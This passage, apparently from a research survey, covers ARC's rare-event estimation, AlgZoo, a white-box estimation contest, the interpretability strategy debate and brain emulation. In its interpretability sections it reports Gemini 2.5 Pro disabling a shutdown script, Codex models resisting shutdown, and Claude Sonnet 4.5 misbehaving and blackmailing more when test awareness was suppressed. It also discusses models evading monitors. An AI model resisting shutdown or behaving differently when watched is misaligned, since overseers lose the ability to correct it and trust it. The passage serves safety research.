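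Both importance-sampling methods beat this method, though it did better than ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton remained interested in it because searching for inputs that produce a rare output sometimes can't succeed. For example, a model might output a cryptographic hash, a code designed so that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen result. The chance of any given result is still easy to estimate by treating the code as random. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate also amounts to adversarial training, which developers already do. An estimate that requires no examples of bad behaviour could offer a new way to make that behaviour rarer.

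ARC's method looks better in later work from outside the organisation, at least for cautious users. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) pointed out that the 2024 comparison adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody could do in practice. Their own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, so a one-in-a-billion event could become nine steps that each happen one time in ten. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, their method beat ARC's on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model.

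When underestimates counted for much more, ARC's method could win, because it tends to guess too high. The error measure from 2024 is of this sort. For a true probability *p* and an estimate *q*, the penalty is

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1.$$

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, but only 1.4 for one ten times too high. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release might well prefer a method that errs on the high side.

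None of these methods is ready for that decision. They estimate the chance of a single token, which a developer could block. The outputs people worry about involve long chains of text or action. The inputs were also strings of independently chosen tokens, unlike real conversations. Importance sampling comes closest to practical use, but mainly because it resembles the searches for bad behaviour that developers already run.

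### Estimating random networks without running them

After the transformer experiments, ARC moved to simpler networks, as the talk *Low probability estimation* describes. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which repeatedly multiply a list of numbers by a grid of weights and apply a simple function to each result. The networks were untrained, with random weights.

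Their method, *cumulant propagation*, uses cumulants, which are numbers that summarise a probability distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones describe how much quantities vary and how they vary together, and higher-order ones measure departures from a bell curve. The method starts with the cumulants of the inputs and approximates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, through to the output, without running any input through the network.

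For a network of width *n*, sampling needs time proportional to *n*²/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best method needs time proportional to only *n*/ε², so its advantage grows with the width. The proof holds for wide networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial functions between them, when the required error is small.

In experiments with networks 256 neurons wide, their best methods beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers they began to do worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most a constant times

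$$\left(\frac{L}{n}\right)^K,$$

where *L* is the number of hidden layers and *K* the highest order of cumulant. With third-order cumulants, doubling the number of layers would then make this limit eight times higher, and doubling the width would bring it back down.

The method did particularly well on rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary runs. Their typical error was below 30 per cent for events as rare as one in 570,000, where sampling with the same computation would nearly always find no cases and estimate zero.

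This matters for the plan because training against a good estimate might teach a model to avoid a disaster that never appears in the samples, which ordinary training can't do. In a small demonstration, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train one network to imitate another. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the method is only guaranteed to be accurate for random weights and training makes the weights less random.

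Nobody deploys random networks, so the result currently has no safety use. ARC is betting that it can start with a random network and adapt the estimator at each training step. In 2025 ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on the first such case, a very wide network with two layers of weights where only the second layer is trained. It had also matched sampling on several purely mathematical problems, such as estimating the chance that random assignments satisfy a random set of logical conditions.

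### Trained networks with a few hundred weights

ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. ARC has spent the most time on the networks that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

| Weights | Length of list | Network's accuracy | ARC's understanding | Accuracy of a version ARC built by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
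| 10 | 2 | Over 99.99% | Full | 100% |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full | 99.99% |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial | 99% |

The smallest network shows what a full explanation involves. With only two numbers, the second largest is the smaller one. The network gives each position a score, and the difference between the scores follows a simple straight-line formula in each of six regions of possible inputs. In four regions the formula always gives the right answer. In the other two it compares the numbers with slightly unequal weights, which differ by about one part in 2¹¹, so it goes wrong when the numbers are almost equal. The error rate should therefore be about

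$$\frac{1}{2\pi \times 2^{11}} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000},$$

which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

ARC also checks whether an explanation is complete by counting the bits of surprising information it contains, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. This explanation contains 14 bits about the individual weights, 4 about the first four regions and 22 about the near-equality in the other two, 40 in total. ARC thinks training plausibly put about that much information into the network, in which case the explanation is no more complicated than necessary.

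Checking regions one by one stops working in larger networks because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. In the 432-weight network, ARC instead worked out what 5 of the 16 neurons do. For example, one tracks the largest number up to the previous step, and another records how much the latest number raised the maximum. The other 11 neurons are harder to explain because they have denser connections and the small errors in each approximation add up.

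ARC cannot yet turn this understanding into a competitive estimate of the network's accuracy. At least for this use, understanding becomes useful only past a threshold, so explaining almost a third of the neurons does not give ARC a third of what the plan requires. Hilton (2026), in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, describes matching sampling as a "practical intermediate target", but one that can be surprisingly hard to reach even for networks of this size.

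AlgZoo's value for safety is indirect. Large language models can easily do the same tasks, so a method that can't fully explain a network with 432 weights is very unlikely to fully explain a language model. Researchers working on ambitious interpretability can use the collection to discover such failures early and with little effort. ARC expects partial success to be useful mainly for tasks such as rare-event estimation, where a better estimate can be valuable even if the explanation is incomplete.

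### An open contest

In 2026 ARC invited outsiders to improve on its methods for random networks through the White-Box Estimation Challenge. Contestants write a program that receives a network's weights and estimates the average output of each neuron in the last layer, within a fixed amount of computation. The programs may use sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best ones to avoid it. The contest also tests whether AI can advance ARC's research, since contestants may have language models write their entries.

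Phase 1 used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*). *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes an entry that used the same fixed, evenly spread set of test inputs for every network. Its squared error was 2.7 times lower than that of random sampling, and its score was 4.2 times better after a bonus for unused computation. This improvement didn't depend on understanding the network.

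AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* specifies networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, and allows enough computation for roughly 65,000 ordinary runs per network. By 10 September the leading entries on the public scoreboard had a mean squared error of about 2 × 10⁻⁸ and used about 15 per cent of the allowed computation. One entry with nearly the same accuracy relied on third-order cumulants and a simplified treatment of fourth-order ones, so contestants were able to build on ARC's approach.

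However, Phase 2 was an easier test of that approach than Phase 1 if the error depends on the number of layers divided by the width. That ratio was 1/8 in Phase 1 and 1/64 in Phase 2, and it was also 1/64 in the four-layer networks on which ARC had already beaten sampling.

Entries closed on 17 October, and a workshop was planned for 11 and 12 December at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The public scores are provisional because AIcrowd awards the prizes for accuracy after running each team's chosen program on new networks. The contest concerns random networks, so the winning program will have no direct safety use.

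### Facts that a network cannot explain

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left doubting that the full plan could work. Matolcsi thought the research had a decent chance of producing a useful technique, much as interpretability research produced sparse autoencoders, but not a principled solution to a large part of alignment. Colleagues at ARC usually gave the plan a 10 to 20 per cent chance of working, and Matolcsi's estimate was much lower.

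Matolcsi's main objection concerns *empirical regularities*, facts about the world that a network has memorised. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack". The full reason involves an election and the history that led up to it, none of which is in the network. Some facts therefore have to be taken as given in any explanation of the network. But if "the model behaves well when people ask it to" could also be taken as given, the explanation would leave out the possibility that the model is only pretending. Matolcsi saw no clear way to decide which facts can be taken as given, and recalled that ARC often put off its hardest questions until it had solved this problem.

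One possible answer is to copy training, which somehow settles which facts a network memorises and which it derives from general principles, without anyone drawing the line by hand. A search for explanations that ran in parallel with training might settle this in the same way, treating "Obama" as a basic fact but tracing deceptive behaviour to its causes. However, training only has to find whatever improves performance. The explanation would have to cover scheming even where scheming made no difference to performance, without also covering countless other details that make no difference.

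Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, replied that the best case for the work rested on an intermediate goal, rather than on the full plan or an accidental discovery. That goal is a formal framework for heuristic arguments, developed enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. Hilton argued that such a framework would probably be useful for something, just as a complete reverse-engineering of a network would be. On this view, rare-event estimation and anomaly detection are test cases that ARC might later replace. Hilton also took other objections seriously, including false alarms in anomaly detection and the danger that the error in an estimate would be larger than the tiny probability of catastrophe being estimated.

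Matolcsi answered that empirical regularities are a problem for the intermediate goal too. Without dealing with them, ARC might explain particular networks that perform simple algorithms, one at a time, but not arbitrary networks. After thinking it over, Hilton agreed that no realistic alignment application could avoid the problem, because any model worth worrying about learns from real data. The only exception Hilton could find was estimating the chance of a mathematically defined catastrophe on mathematically defined inputs, which Hilton did not find especially compelling. Hilton still expected the problem to become easier once ARC had a working notion of explanation, but accepted that ARC should work on both in parallel to some extent.

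This concession weakens the case that reaching the intermediate goal would be a useful partial result. A framework that covered only formal problems could be a major mathematical achievement and still fail the first test of standalone safety value, because no developer could use it on a real model.

ARC has since made some progress on the related question of how to handle real-world inputs. *A Mike's-Eye View* proposes learning about the inputs from samples while still analysing the network mechanistically. The reasoning is that training may have shaped the network to fool people, but nothing has shaped the world's data in that way. For example, if inputs follow a bell curve with an unknown average, an estimator can measure the average from samples and calculate the rest. This separates facts about the inputs from facts about the network, but it doesn't determine which facts stored in the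 network need an explanation. ARC describes the remaining work as a series of bounded technical questions, on which it has spent very little time.

### Christiano's bet

Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026 and set out the case for it in *Returning to ARC*. ARC's plan depends on two bets. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which Christiano considers very likely. Mathematicians and physicists have nearly always explained surprising results eventually. But nobody can calculate from GPT-5.6's weights what share of a set of mathematics problems it will solve.

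The second bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. Mathematicians discover and explain patterns by hand, so perhaps a training process that discovers more complicated patterns can have a counterpart that explains them. Christiano puts the chance of this below 50 per cent. The evidence from AlgZoo is not encouraging, since training easily produced a 432-weight network that ARC's researchers have not fully explained despite substantial effort. But they analysed it largely by hand, and the bet is about automated methods that do not exist yet.

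Combining the 10 per cent chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals with some smaller ways the work could help, Christiano thinks ARC's next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent of its current level, for example from 20 to 19.6 per cent. To see what this implies, suppose that success would halve the risk and ignore the smaller benefits. ARC's work over those years would then have to raise the chance of success by 4 percentage points:

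$$0.04 \times 0.5 \times 20\% = 0.4\%.$$

Christiano says one of the main arguments against joining ARC is that existing alignment methods may well be able to cope with broadly superhuman AI if developers apply them properly. The greater danger may be that developers won't do so, in which case more work on existing methods could do more good than searching for a replacement.

Christiano also thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance that its researchers will find out within 6 to 12 months. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of identifying structure in a network and using it to correct an estimate. It says that finding a good example on a simple kind of computation would be a "huge win", and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

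## Should interpretability aim at full understanding or at tools that work now?

Tools that work now have the better record so far at making current models safer. The case for full understanding depends mostly on future models, so it is harder to test, although some findings from late 2026 support it. Interpretability researchers have publicly debated this choice since December 2025, and their field has the best-documented case of a team giving up its full goal for partial results.

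### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

In *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues announced that they had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. They would instead work on problems that need solving before artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

They were disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, including their own. Meanwhile, models had started to do things worth investigating, such as cheating on tasks and behaving differently in tests, and researchers struggled to explain this behaviour with most existing techniques. A modern model generates its words partly at random, reasons at length and uses other software, so a single action can depend on thousands of passes through the network. Networks also "self-repair". When a researcher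 switches off one part to find out what it does, other parts may compensate, which makes that part look less important than it was.

Nanda's team thinks that a network contains some clear structure that explains the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Past successes came from studying the clear structure, and researchers have made little progress on the rest. If this picture is right, the first part of the work brings most of the benefit, and full understanding adds little for the extra effort.

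The team called complete reverse-engineering one bet among several. It argued that an additional researcher would probably do more good on other work, not that everyone should switch. It wants its research to be useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the next two to five.

### What sparse autoencoders delivered

Much of the disappointment concerned sparse autoencoders, which researchers developed because neurons, the basic units of a network, seemed hard to interpret. Many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, and Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for people to understand. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons, so each neuron helps represent several concepts.

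A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the concepts again. It takes *h*, the list of numbers that describes the first network's activity at one layer, and converts it into a much longer list *f* in which nearly every entry is zero. It then rebuilds the original from *f*:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1), \qquad \hat{h} = W_2 f + b_2.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In a standard version, training adjusts the weights *W* and the offsets *b* to minimise

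$$\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, the second penalises using many entries at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Each entry of *f* is a *feature*, which researchers label by looking at the texts that give it a large value. One feature might respond to legal language and another to French.

In 2024, Nanda's team judged its autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt *h* with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be before the features became useful.

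The error was large at the time. Bushnaq (2024) pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when researchers replaced a language model's activity at one layer with the rebuilt version, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The usual way of reporting results hid this. A model's *loss* measures how bad its predictions are, and each further reduction takes more computing power than the last, so a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is far worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Nanda and Leo Gao, who later took opposite sides on full understanding, broadly agreed with Bushnaq.

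Nanda's team learned more from practical tasks. Contrary to the team's expectations, classifiers built from a few readable features mostly did no better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at removing chosen knowledge from a model, known as unlearning.

They did better when researchers did not know what to look for. In one project, they revealed features that respond to a person or thing only if the model can recall facts about it. Researchers could change these features to make the model invent an answer to a question it would otherwise have declined, or decline a simple question it could have answered.

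The team concluded that sparse autoencoders are good for discovering things researchers didn't expect, but that a researcher who already knows what to study should collect examples of it instead. Sparse autoencoders therefore have some safety value on their own, though less than the team had hoped when it adopted them as a possible way to make any activity inside a model readable.

### How to choose a proxy task

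Nanda's team now measures its progress with proxy tasks. A researcher first picks a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help AGI go well, such as stopping models from acting differently when tested. Because the goal concerns future models, the researcher then needs a proxy, which is a related task on a current model. The main requirement is that success on the proxy would convince the researcher that the goal is closer.

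In one project, researchers wanted to control what a model learns from flawed data. Their proxy task was to stop the model from learning a misleading clue that appeared in every training example, without changing the data. After several failures, they succeeded by blocking internal activity associated with the unwanted concept. A proxy task can also test understanding. Someone who claims to know why a model deceives people should be able to find a small change to the prompt that stops the deception.

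The team also lets researchers follow their curiosity, but recommends a time limit, ideally about two weeks, after which the researcher looks for a task that confirms the finding. It suggests trying the simplest methods first. In one of its experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown instruction took priority, the model always complied, so they never had to examine its internal activity. This explanation may not cover every model, since the research group Palisade found that some Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown.

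### The test-awareness result

The team's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which partly suppressing the model's awareness of being tested raised its rate of misaligned behaviour from 0 to about 8 per cent. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic did this with a *steering vector*. In the simplest version, researchers run the model on two prompts, one that resembles a test and one that does not, and subtract the second record of internal activity from the first:

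$$v = h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{real}}.$$

While the model works on new prompts, they replace its activity *h* with

$$h' = h - \alpha v,$$

where α sets the strength of the change. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it despite years of work on them.

Lindsey's group did not fully understand what the vector did. It might have been partly related to good behaviour as well as to tests, so removing it could have caused the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. Nanda's team doubts this happened but says researchers must check for it. Several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it misbehave more, so a researcher who measured only those mentions could have ended the investigation too early.

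The example is good evidence that incomplete understanding can be useful, but weaker evidence for choosing tasks in advance, as Nanda's team does. Lindsey's group began by asking what would happen if it steered the model towards believing it was in real use, and found that the model blackmailed people more often. According to Nanda's team, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful along the way.

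### When a proxy task misleads

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being useful when people optimise for it. Nanda's team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". If the model makes such an admission in 95 of the 100 lies in a test set, the detector scores 95 per cent. If a later model makes one in only 5 of every 100 lies, the detector misses the other 95, although its score on the old test set is unchanged.

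The team recommends regularly searching for ways that progress on a task could fail to bring progress towards its goal. This helps with failures that researchers can think of, but nobody can yet check a task against the future models it is supposed to represent. Ambitious research has the same problem with its proxies. For example, the accuracy of sparse autoencoders improved for months, but this didn't show whether researchers were any closer to understanding networks.

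### The case for full understanding

Gao replied four days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, arguing partly by analogy with debugging software. A programmer can make a program print messages as it runs and learn a little from each attempt, or use a debugger to inspect its internal state and discover several wrong assumptions at once. Understanding a network could similarly settle questions that its behaviour leaves open, such as whether it is scheming.

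Gao also argues that understanding is more likely to carry over to future systems. Developers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working, and Gao expects many pragmatic methods to fail eventually. A commenter on the essay added that using a signal from inside a model gives the model an incentive to obscure that signal. Deeper understanding might let developers correct a problem at its source and might be harder to evade.

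Nanda's team worries that research without practical tasks has no reliable feedback, but Gao thinks ambitious work can measure its progress. One test replaces a feature's real activity with the activity predicted from its written description, then checks whether the model performs as well as before. Another, *causal scrubbing*, tests a proposed *circuit*, the part of a network said to produce some behaviour. It swaps in activity from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference.

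Every existing interpretability technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures the field can devise. Gao concludes that there is plenty of room to improve and that researchers should move gradually from weaker measures to stronger ones. But researchers can't use a measure to compare techniques that all score zero on it, so for now they have to rely on the weaker measures, which may mislead them as any proxy can.

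Gao's best evidence of progress is a comparison of two circuits. In 2022 researchers studied how GPT-2, a small language model, completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". Their circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, which move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500 in total. The researchers did not try to explain the MLP layers, the network's other main type of layer.

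Gao's team at OpenAI instead trained new models in which most of the weights are zero. With this approach, called *circuit sparsity*, they could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity using about six channels and neurons, and a researcher can often understand a whole circuit in a day. The team also used a slightly stricter test, fixing everything outside the circuit at its average value over all the training text, whereas the 2022 researchers used averages over text from the task itself.

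Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because the 2022 researchers explained an existing model while OpenAI's team built new ones to be easier to explain. Neurons picked at random from the new models are also much harder to understand than those in the published circuits. Gao does not expect the method to scale to the largest models, but hopes it could produce a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, which would teach researchers how to attempt GPT-2.

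Another commenter asked what full understanding could mean. If it means that one person can answer any question about a model, that person would need to hold as much detail as the model does. Time to look things up would not solve this, because to be certain of an answer, the person would still have to prove that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it. Advocates of full understanding could accept good but uncertain arguments, but the commenter saw no reason to call that ambitious rather than pragmatic.

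This is a strong objection to a literal reading of "fully understand". ARC avoids part of it by looking for explanations that only a computer needs to follow, though it has struggled even with tiny networks. The two programmes still differ in practice. Gao wants to start with small models that researchers can understand rigorously, while Nanda's team thinks small models are so unlike the most advanced ones that work on them needs a special justification. The commenter wanted most of the ambitious projects to continue as part of a wider portfolio, so the two sides may disagree more about aims than about funding.

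### Is most progress marginal?

In the longer argument that followed the DeepMind team's announcement, Richard, the commenter who had invoked Newton and Darwin, said that a generation of AI safety researchers had become "marginalist" and that large parts of the field no longer even aspired to solve misalignment. Richard's examples included safety cases and frightening demonstrations of AI. Pragmatic interpretability seemed to Richard like a more principled step in the same direction.

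Another commenter, Rohin, replied that the vast majority of progress is marginal, and that many people sincerely expect such work to reduce the risk substantially. For instance, monitoring models' written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure of that beforehand.

Richard then regretted the word "marginalist" because it combined two complaints, one about work that mainly influences politics and the other about engineering that tries to make models safer without a scientific understanding of them. He worried that pragmatic interpretability would aim for engineering but end up as persuasion. For example, a project to stop models acting differently in tests might help developers repair them, or it might only provide better evidence for convincing politicians and company leaders. But even the second outcome could improve safety by itself if the evidence persuaded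 a company not to release a dangerous model.

Rohin also questioned whether Richard's views were consistent. Richard thought the chance of catastrophe was below 50 per cent, but he expected little from engineering. This seemed odd because, on a logistic success curve, ordinary improvements help most when the chance of success is middling. The two views are compatible if people cannot tell which changes are improvements, and Richard was unsure whether most such work helps or harms. Rohin accepted that any part of the field has at least a 10 per cent chance of making things worse, but still expected a substantial benefit on average.

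How much a team sacrifices by leaving the ambitious programme depends on who remains. Suppose again that full success is worth 100 and has a 10 per cent chance, and that a team that leaves has a 60 per cent chance of producing a useful tool if the field misses. If one departure lowers the field's chance to 9 per cent, the tool has to be worth only 1.8. If every team leaves and the chance falls to zero, the break-even value is

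$$\frac{0.10 \times 100}{0.60} \approx 17.$$

So the DeepMind team's argument about the next researcher could be right while others continue, but not if everyone acts on it. The numbers are only illustrative, because neither the DeepMind team nor Gao estimated the chance of full success.

### Training an AI to understand another AI

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes a middle position: training an AI assistant to understand a model on people's behalf. The assistant learns a task that should require knowledge of the model's internal structure, such as predicting what will happen when researchers alter the model's activity. The training also requires the assistant to express what it has learned in a form people can use.

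*Predictive concept decoders* are an early example. The assistant has an encoder, which compresses a model's internal activity into a short list of concepts, and a decoder, which predicts the model's behaviour from that list alone. After training on a large amount of web text, the decoder also learns to answer people's questions. People can inspect the list and check many of the answers by experiment.

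Under the proposal, the assistant would have to understand the model fully, and people would use the practical results. But good predictions on the training data do not prove that the assistant understands the model, since it may have found shortcuts. When people cannot check its answers, they face the same problem as with ARC's two reporters. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are similar, but use a written description instead of the list of concepts.

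### Are single neurons understandable after all?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged the reason for building sparse autoencoders, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata's team counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. They estimated that roughly 90 per cent of these halves have one main function, about 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons by its most generous measure.

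Cammarata attributes much of the earlier confusion to weak tools and flawed network designs. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image model that shaped the early field, were easy to interpret. After ordinary design improvements, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent were easy to interpret. Many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things also expanded what they detect step by step during training. One first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

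Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job and how much weak activity to include. Other work supports the hypothesis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, found that short descriptions of neurons predict when they will respond. Keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the selected parts of one model's layers raised its loss by just 2.9 per cent.

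The same test gives less encouraging results for larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeats it on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has about 35 times as many neurons, so it still needed about 20 times as many per token. A researcher might understand each neuron easily and still be unable to follow so many acting together. Bushnaq's warning about loss applies here too, because a 2.9 per cent rise may represent a considerable drop in ability.

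Responding to the Goodfire work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that interpretability researchers originally hoped to anticipate unexpected behaviour, including in models not yet built. A description of what a neuron does on familiar text may not predict what it will do in a new situation. It is also unclear whether the findings apply to leading companies' models, whose designs are secret.

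Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful for safety work in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from an Anthropic fellowship programme. They treated each neuron as a built-in steering vector that switches on in certain contexts and adds a fixed pattern to the network's activity, adding more of it when the neuron responds more strongly. Neurons chosen by their descriptions and effects generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

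They also helped show that most of the unlearning methods in the study appear to hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it. A developer could use that finding immediately, because a model that still contains the knowledge might reveal it later.

### Whose predictions have fared better?

Nanda's team predicted that incomplete understanding would be enough for useful safety work, and results from the past year support this. Researchers used methods that give only partial understanding to trace Claude Opus 4.6's unexpected Russian answers to faulty training data and to detect test awareness that did not appear in a model's output. The team's advice to try simple methods first has also held up. In the AuditBench experiments, the three tools that improved on ordinary chat did not examine the model's internal activity.

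Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar shift at Anthropic. For years the interpretability team's main aim was to understand networks fully. It now gives more attention to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, particularly detecting misalignment that models don't express and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues some basic research on how models think and generalise.

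However, one of Lindsey's reasons supports Gao's warning that pragmatic methods will fail. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Nanda's team solved the shutdown case by reading the model's reasoning, but that method may not work for much longer. Anthropic is responding by developing monitors that read a model's internal activity. These monitors do not require full understanding, but they may depend on what researchers learn while pursuing it.

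The neuron findings also partly support the ambitious side. Nanda's team listed superposition first among the obstacles to reverse-engineering, and that obstacle now looks smaller. Cammarata spent many months studying neurons and circuits, the kind of open-ended research that might have ended early under a two-week limit. But Shone and Dunlap then tested neurons on practical tasks, as Nanda's team recommends, and found which uses were worthwhile.

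Gao's larger prediction, that deep understanding will keep working when models change, remains mostly untested. Cammarata reports similar findings in models with up to trillions of weights. This is encouraging, but these models are still transformers. No one has shown that understanding single neurons can rule out a hidden goal. Anthropic's shift makes the prediction harder to test, since fewer researchers now work mainly towards full understanding. The shift also weakens the DeepMind team's original argument for leaving, because each further departure takes away more of the field's remaining chance of success.

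## What use to safety is an emulation of part of a brain?

Emulating part of a brain has not yet made any AI system safer. The most promising part to emulate is the set of circuits behind human social drives, which could guide the design of an AI's rewards even if nobody ever emulates the rest. Brain emulation would start from a kind of mind that people already know, whereas interpretability researchers try to understand minds that training has produced.

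### Why emulate a whole brain?

Besides people's long experience of one another, Bostrom gave two reasons to expect an emulated person to be safer than other advanced AI. It should have human motives and values, because it copies a person instead of learning from scratch. Building one would also require huge investments in scanning equipment, so other people should have advance warning.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap led by the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault, points out flaws in all of this. Human motives include aggression and a desire for power, people might not be able to follow a mind that runs much faster than theirs, and rough simulations could help people build better ones sooner. But an emulation only has to be safer than the alternatives. The roadmap mentions a workshop whose participants judged emulation to be potentially the most useful contribution of neuroscience to AI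 safety, but also the least feasible.

Whole brain emulation looks all or nothing because its two requirements are of little use apart. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, describes them as a scan of one person's brain and a set of rules for how neurons respond and change. Nobody can run the scan without the rules, and the rules alone don't describe any particular person.

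An emulation might lose its safety benefit if it were even slightly inaccurate. Researchers understand fairly well how a neuron responds over milliseconds, but not how its connections change over hours and days. Most simulations therefore keep the connections fixed, so they can't learn, and their behaviour may be plausible for only seconds or minutes. According to the memo, an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules would probably resemble someone after long-term drug use, recognisable but with altered emotions and personality, which would undermine the main reason for trusting it.

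An emulation may also come too late. Max Schons, in an article released with the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, guessed that a first human emulation might cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive by the late 2040s, but could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. The memo predicts AGI well before then, and estimates that even with superintelligent help, emulating a human would take at least six months and more realistically over a year. One emulation running at human speed would occupy about 20,000 advanced AI chips and cost about $40,000 an hour.

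### What simulated flies can do

The newest brain simulations are of fruit flies. They start from a *connectome*, a map of which neurons connect to which. Mineault explains the simplest method in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. In 2024 Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same settings and set the strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i* at

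$$w_{ij} = g\,A_{ij}.$$

Here *A*<sub>ij</sub> is the number of contact points between the two neurons, with a minus sign if the connection is inhibitory. The constant *g* is the same for the whole brain, and the researchers found it by trial and error. This crude model still reproduced some of a fly's feeding and grooming behaviour.

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, presented a similar model that controls a simulated body but can't form memories. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the model has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections, and it walks and grooms with 91 per cent accuracy.

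In September the Janelia research campus, Google and their partners released a map of a male fly's central nervous system (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*). It covers more than 166,000 neurons in the brain and the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Having the cord makes it easier to connect a simulated brain to a body. Within two weeks people had posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations with published code did not link sensation to movement through the fly's own wiring. The virtual fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had learned a single track and made little use of visual input.

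These fly brain simulations have no direct safety use, since a fly has no human values to copy. They test whether wiring is enough to reproduce behaviour, but flies are a favourable case because their brains differ little between individuals and their wiring determines most of what they do. Learning matters much more in the mammalian cortex. A researcher quoted by MIT's McGovern Institute concludes that a wiring diagram is not enough to simulate a brain, and wants to add the chemistry of each connection and recordings of the whole animal's activity.

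### Copying the visual system

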